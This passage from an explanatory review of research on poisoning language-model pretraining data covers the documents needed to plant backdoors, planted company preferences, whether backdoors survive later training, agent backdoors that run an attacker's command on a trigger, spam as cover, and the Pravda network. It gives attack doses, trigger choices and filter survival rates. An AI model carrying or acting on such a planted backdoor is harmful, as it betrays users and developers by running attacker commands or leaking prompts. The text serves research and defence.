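The triggers clearly worked despite the huge amount of other text. But 25,600 is about a hundred times 250, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough at this scale. Godey and colleagues also don't report whether the triggers still worked after instruction tuning.

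### A fixed count or a fixed share

Earlier work described poison as a share of the training data. Measuring it by share or by number of documents gives very different forecasts for large models. Suppose that 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each are just enough to change a model trained on 12 billion tokens. A model trained on more data would need proportionally more documents if the share matters, but still only 250 if the number does.

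| Training set (tokens) | Documents needed, fixed count | Documents needed, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion | 250 | 5,417 |
| 15 trillion | 250 | 312,500 |

Souly and colleagues' experiments support the fixed count in the second row, but the third row is an extrapolation. If the fixed count still holds there, a larger training set gives no protection, and may make an attack easier because it includes more pages that an attacker could reach.

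Rare triggers help explain why the number of planted documents could matter more than their share of the training data. If a phrase appears in 250 documents and is followed by gibberish every time, the model has no examples of the phrase being followed by anything else. Adding a billion documents without the phrase doesn't change that. A planted claim about a familiar subject, however, competes with ordinary pages. Suppose someone plants 250 pages that praise one airline, and 1,000 ordinary pages prefer its rival. The planted pages are 20% of the pages about the two airlines. If the training set grows tenfold and the ordinary pages grow with it, that share drops to 2.4%.

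General damage to a model also follows the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without planting a backdoor and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed this rule:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are fitted constants. Halder and colleagues prove that a should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the damage. In their training runs, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. In a simplified model, they get such exponents when rare examples carry a lot of useful information, because training that gives those examples more weight also gives the poison more influence.

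A backdoor can therefore work even when the planted text is far too small a share of the training data to affect the model's average quality. Good scores on ordinary tests are thus weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured poison as a share of training tokens. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. A gibberish backdoor clearly worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens (1 million), but not at 0.0001% (100,000). These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. Because the 2024 study used the same amount of data for every model, it could not show whether the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or their share.

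### Planted opinions about companies

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated how often planted comments survive filtering and also tested whether such comments change a model. The University of Washington group trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter. They planted short texts that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, with one pair per model. For each pair, they used 40 texts in training and kept 20 for testing. A score of 50% would mean that the model assigned a higher probability to statements favoring one company as often as to statements favoring the other.

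The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the favored company's score, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning, by dose (0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1%) | After instruction tuning, by dose (0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 / 9.5 / 18.6 | 1.8 / 5.5 / 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 / 16.0 / 20.1 | 3.1 / 5.3 / 5.6 |
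| 260 million | 6.5 / 15.1 / 19.6 | 4.2 / 2.9 / 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 / 17.6 / 20.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 / 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 / 18.7 / 19.0 | 2.3 / 3.3 / 2.6 |

At the highest dose, instruction tuning left about 40% of the shift in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. At the two lower doses, the largest model kept 18% to 21% of it. These last differences are small. With 20 test questions for each of three pairs, a gap of two or three points is one or two questions.

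Before instruction tuning, the shifts tracked the number of planted tokens more closely than their share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, they rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. This is surprising because the larger training set must also contain more ordinary text about these companies, which should dilute the planted text. Perhaps little of that ordinary text compares the companies directly, or perhaps larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

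These small percentages also amount to a lot of text. At 0.1%, the largest model was trained on about 52 million planted tokens, equivalent to around a million short comments. The planted tokens came from only 40 texts, so each text appeared about 26,000 times.

The University of Washington group apply their survival estimate of 0.13% to the figure of 250 documents. At that rate, getting 250 comments into a training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. But a comment of around 50 tokens is much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues planted. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need 8,400 comments, and therefore attempts on about 6.5 million pages. None of these studies isolates the effect of document length.

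### Which effects survive later training

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so Zhang and colleagues gave their poisoned models instruction tuning and then preference training, with data for both helpfulness and safety. Of the four behaviors they tested at a dose of 0.1%, three survived this training: writing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the text of a private prompt after a trigger, and favoring one product or false fact over another without any trigger.

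The fourth was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, but the trigger still changed their answers, often into incoherent text. The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. At 0.1% it worked on up to 100% of prompts after all the later training, and it still worked at 0.001%.

Souly and colleagues tested whether later training weakens the backdoor in their language-switching models. They trained Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for teaching a model to answer harmful requests safely, and the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

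This test may be too favorable to the developer, since the examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behavior. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could choose such examples only by luck. Safety training is an exception, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests anyway. That could be why the harmful-request backdoor disappeared in the 2024 study while the gibberish backdoor survived.

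In the newest and most worrying result, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) built small AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by writing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. All later training used clean data.

With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and in about 51% of single attempts. A trigger made of unusual characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts, also with 32 attempts each. Without the trigger, the agents almost never wrote the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

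Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger as the models grew. With the natural trigger, the rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. By contrast, larger models kept less of the company preferences after instruction tuning. One possible reason is that ordinary instruction data rarely contains the trigger, so nothing corrects the planted association, but it does contain many balanced answers to ordinary questions, which may weaken the preferences. That would not explain why product preferences survived in the 2024 study, so the effect of model size remains unsettled.

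The results for these agents also show that 250 documents is far from a general rule. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked on 0% of prompts in every run. With 2,500 documents and the unusual trigger, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. The comparison is not quite fair, since the documents were only about 200 tokens long and Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests once. But the behavior was also more complex and had to survive more training, and either could raise the amount of planted text needed.

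Whether an attack works also depends on how the planted documents present the behavior, so the number of documents alone isn't enough to predict it. At the same dose of 0.1%, two ways of writing the documents gave success rates of 92.7% and 3.2%.

### Does ordinary spam help an attacker?

Spam might make poisoning easier in at least three ways: planted text could be harder to spot among similar spam, weak filtering could let both through, or repeated spam could become an unintended trigger. None of these has direct experimental support.

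Automatic filters are more likely to remove planted documents that look like spam. In the cleaner version of ChineseWebText, filtering kept roughly 9% of the polluted tokens and 43% of the normal ones. If planted documents survived at the same rates, an attacker who wanted 250 of them in the finished set would have to start with about 2,800 that looked like spam, or 580 that looked normal. Spam offers better cover against a person who searches the finished data for something odd, because one more strange page would hardly stand out.

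Text that resembles the poison could also change what a model learns from it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model generated lists of numbers. The model was instructed to answer in German for a user called Michael and had no instruction for other users. A second model fine-tuned only on a few thousand of Michael's lists kept answering in English. When the training data also included the other users' lists, the second model learned to answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael.

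The clean lists presumably helped because the model could learn from them that only Michael's lists were different. Similarly, a planted page might have more effect if the training set also contained many similar pages without the trigger. But the result came from fine-tuning on closely matched examples, and spam pages are much less uniform, so it is a reason to test the idea with spam but doesn't show that spam has this effect.

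Weak filtering is the most plausible of the three. If a language's filters let through more text of every kind, they will also let through more planted text. The gambling pages in the Thai part of FineWeb2 show that spam can survive filters that developers adapted from English. They don't show that planted text survives at the same rate, since a fluent false article and a page of betting slogans differ greatly in the features that filters check.

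The University of Washington group's warning about languages with little text online is untested, since none of the poisoning experiments compared languages. It probably applies more to some kinds of poison than to others. An attacker planting a backdoor with a rare trigger may gain little from targeting a small language, because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. An attacker planting claims or opinions could gain a lot, because a few hundred articles may be most of what a small language has on an obscure subject.

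Spam pages resemble poisoned documents, so they might create a trigger by accident. Chinese lottery spam puts one slogan after another, often on thousands of sites. If 250 documents can teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, thousands of spam pages should be able to teach it to follow one slogan with more. In a base model, this would be ordinary next-token prediction.

Planted text becomes a problem only if the association it creates survives later training and shows up in an assistant's answers. GPT-4o's trouble with the spam phrases in its vocabulary is consistent with such an association surviving, but under-trained tokens could cause the same trouble. The lottery slogans in OpenAI's tool calls are weaker evidence, because a backdoor needs a trigger and the slogans appeared when nothing in the prompt resembled gambling.

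Spam could also work against an attacker. If someone chose a common spam phrase as a trigger, the training set would already contain thousands of pages where other text follows it. The planted examples would have to compete with those pages, and avoiding that competition is the main advantage of a rare phrase.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, is the best-known real case of mass-produced text that may be aimed at AI systems. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages, and they attract few human readers. Some researchers therefore suspect that the operators want to influence chatbots, a practice they call "LLM grooming". But the operators may only want search traffic or the appearance of wide support, in which case the articles are spam rather than poison.

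NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. It tested 15 false claims with three kinds of prompt, including leading questions and requests to write propaganda. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to the network's articles.

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), a study from later that year, found much less. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of the answers and references to the network in 8%. The references appeared mostly in answers to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that a lack of good sources explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

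Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard started with claims the network was known to spread and sometimes pushed the chatbot towards them. This is a good way to find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see one. The shares of answers that linked to the network, 12% and 8%, are much closer than the headline figures.

Neither study shows that the network changed what a model had learned. A link to an article usually means that the chatbot found it through live search, and the same model might never mention the claim without search. If an answer repeats the claim without a link, the claim could have come from training, an uncited search result, or the wording of the question.

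The timing of a story can sometimes show whether a model learned it in training or found it through live search. A model can't have learned a story newer than its training data, so a story like DuckDuckGo's false report of Donald Trump's death must have come from live search. Removing the bad pages from the search results can correct such an error within hours. A model that learned a false claim in pretraining can repeat it with search turned off, long after the original pages are gone.

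The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, according to NewsGuard, which is enough to matter if they survive filtering. If only 1% reached a training set, that would be 36,000 documents, more than Godey and colleagues used for either of their triggers. But those triggers were rare phrases that nothing contradicted, while most of the network's claims concern the war in Ukraine and other subjects with extensive news coverage. A lasting effect is more likely on minor stories that few other sites mention. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to question a model with search turned off and compare it with a model trained on the same data without the network's articles.
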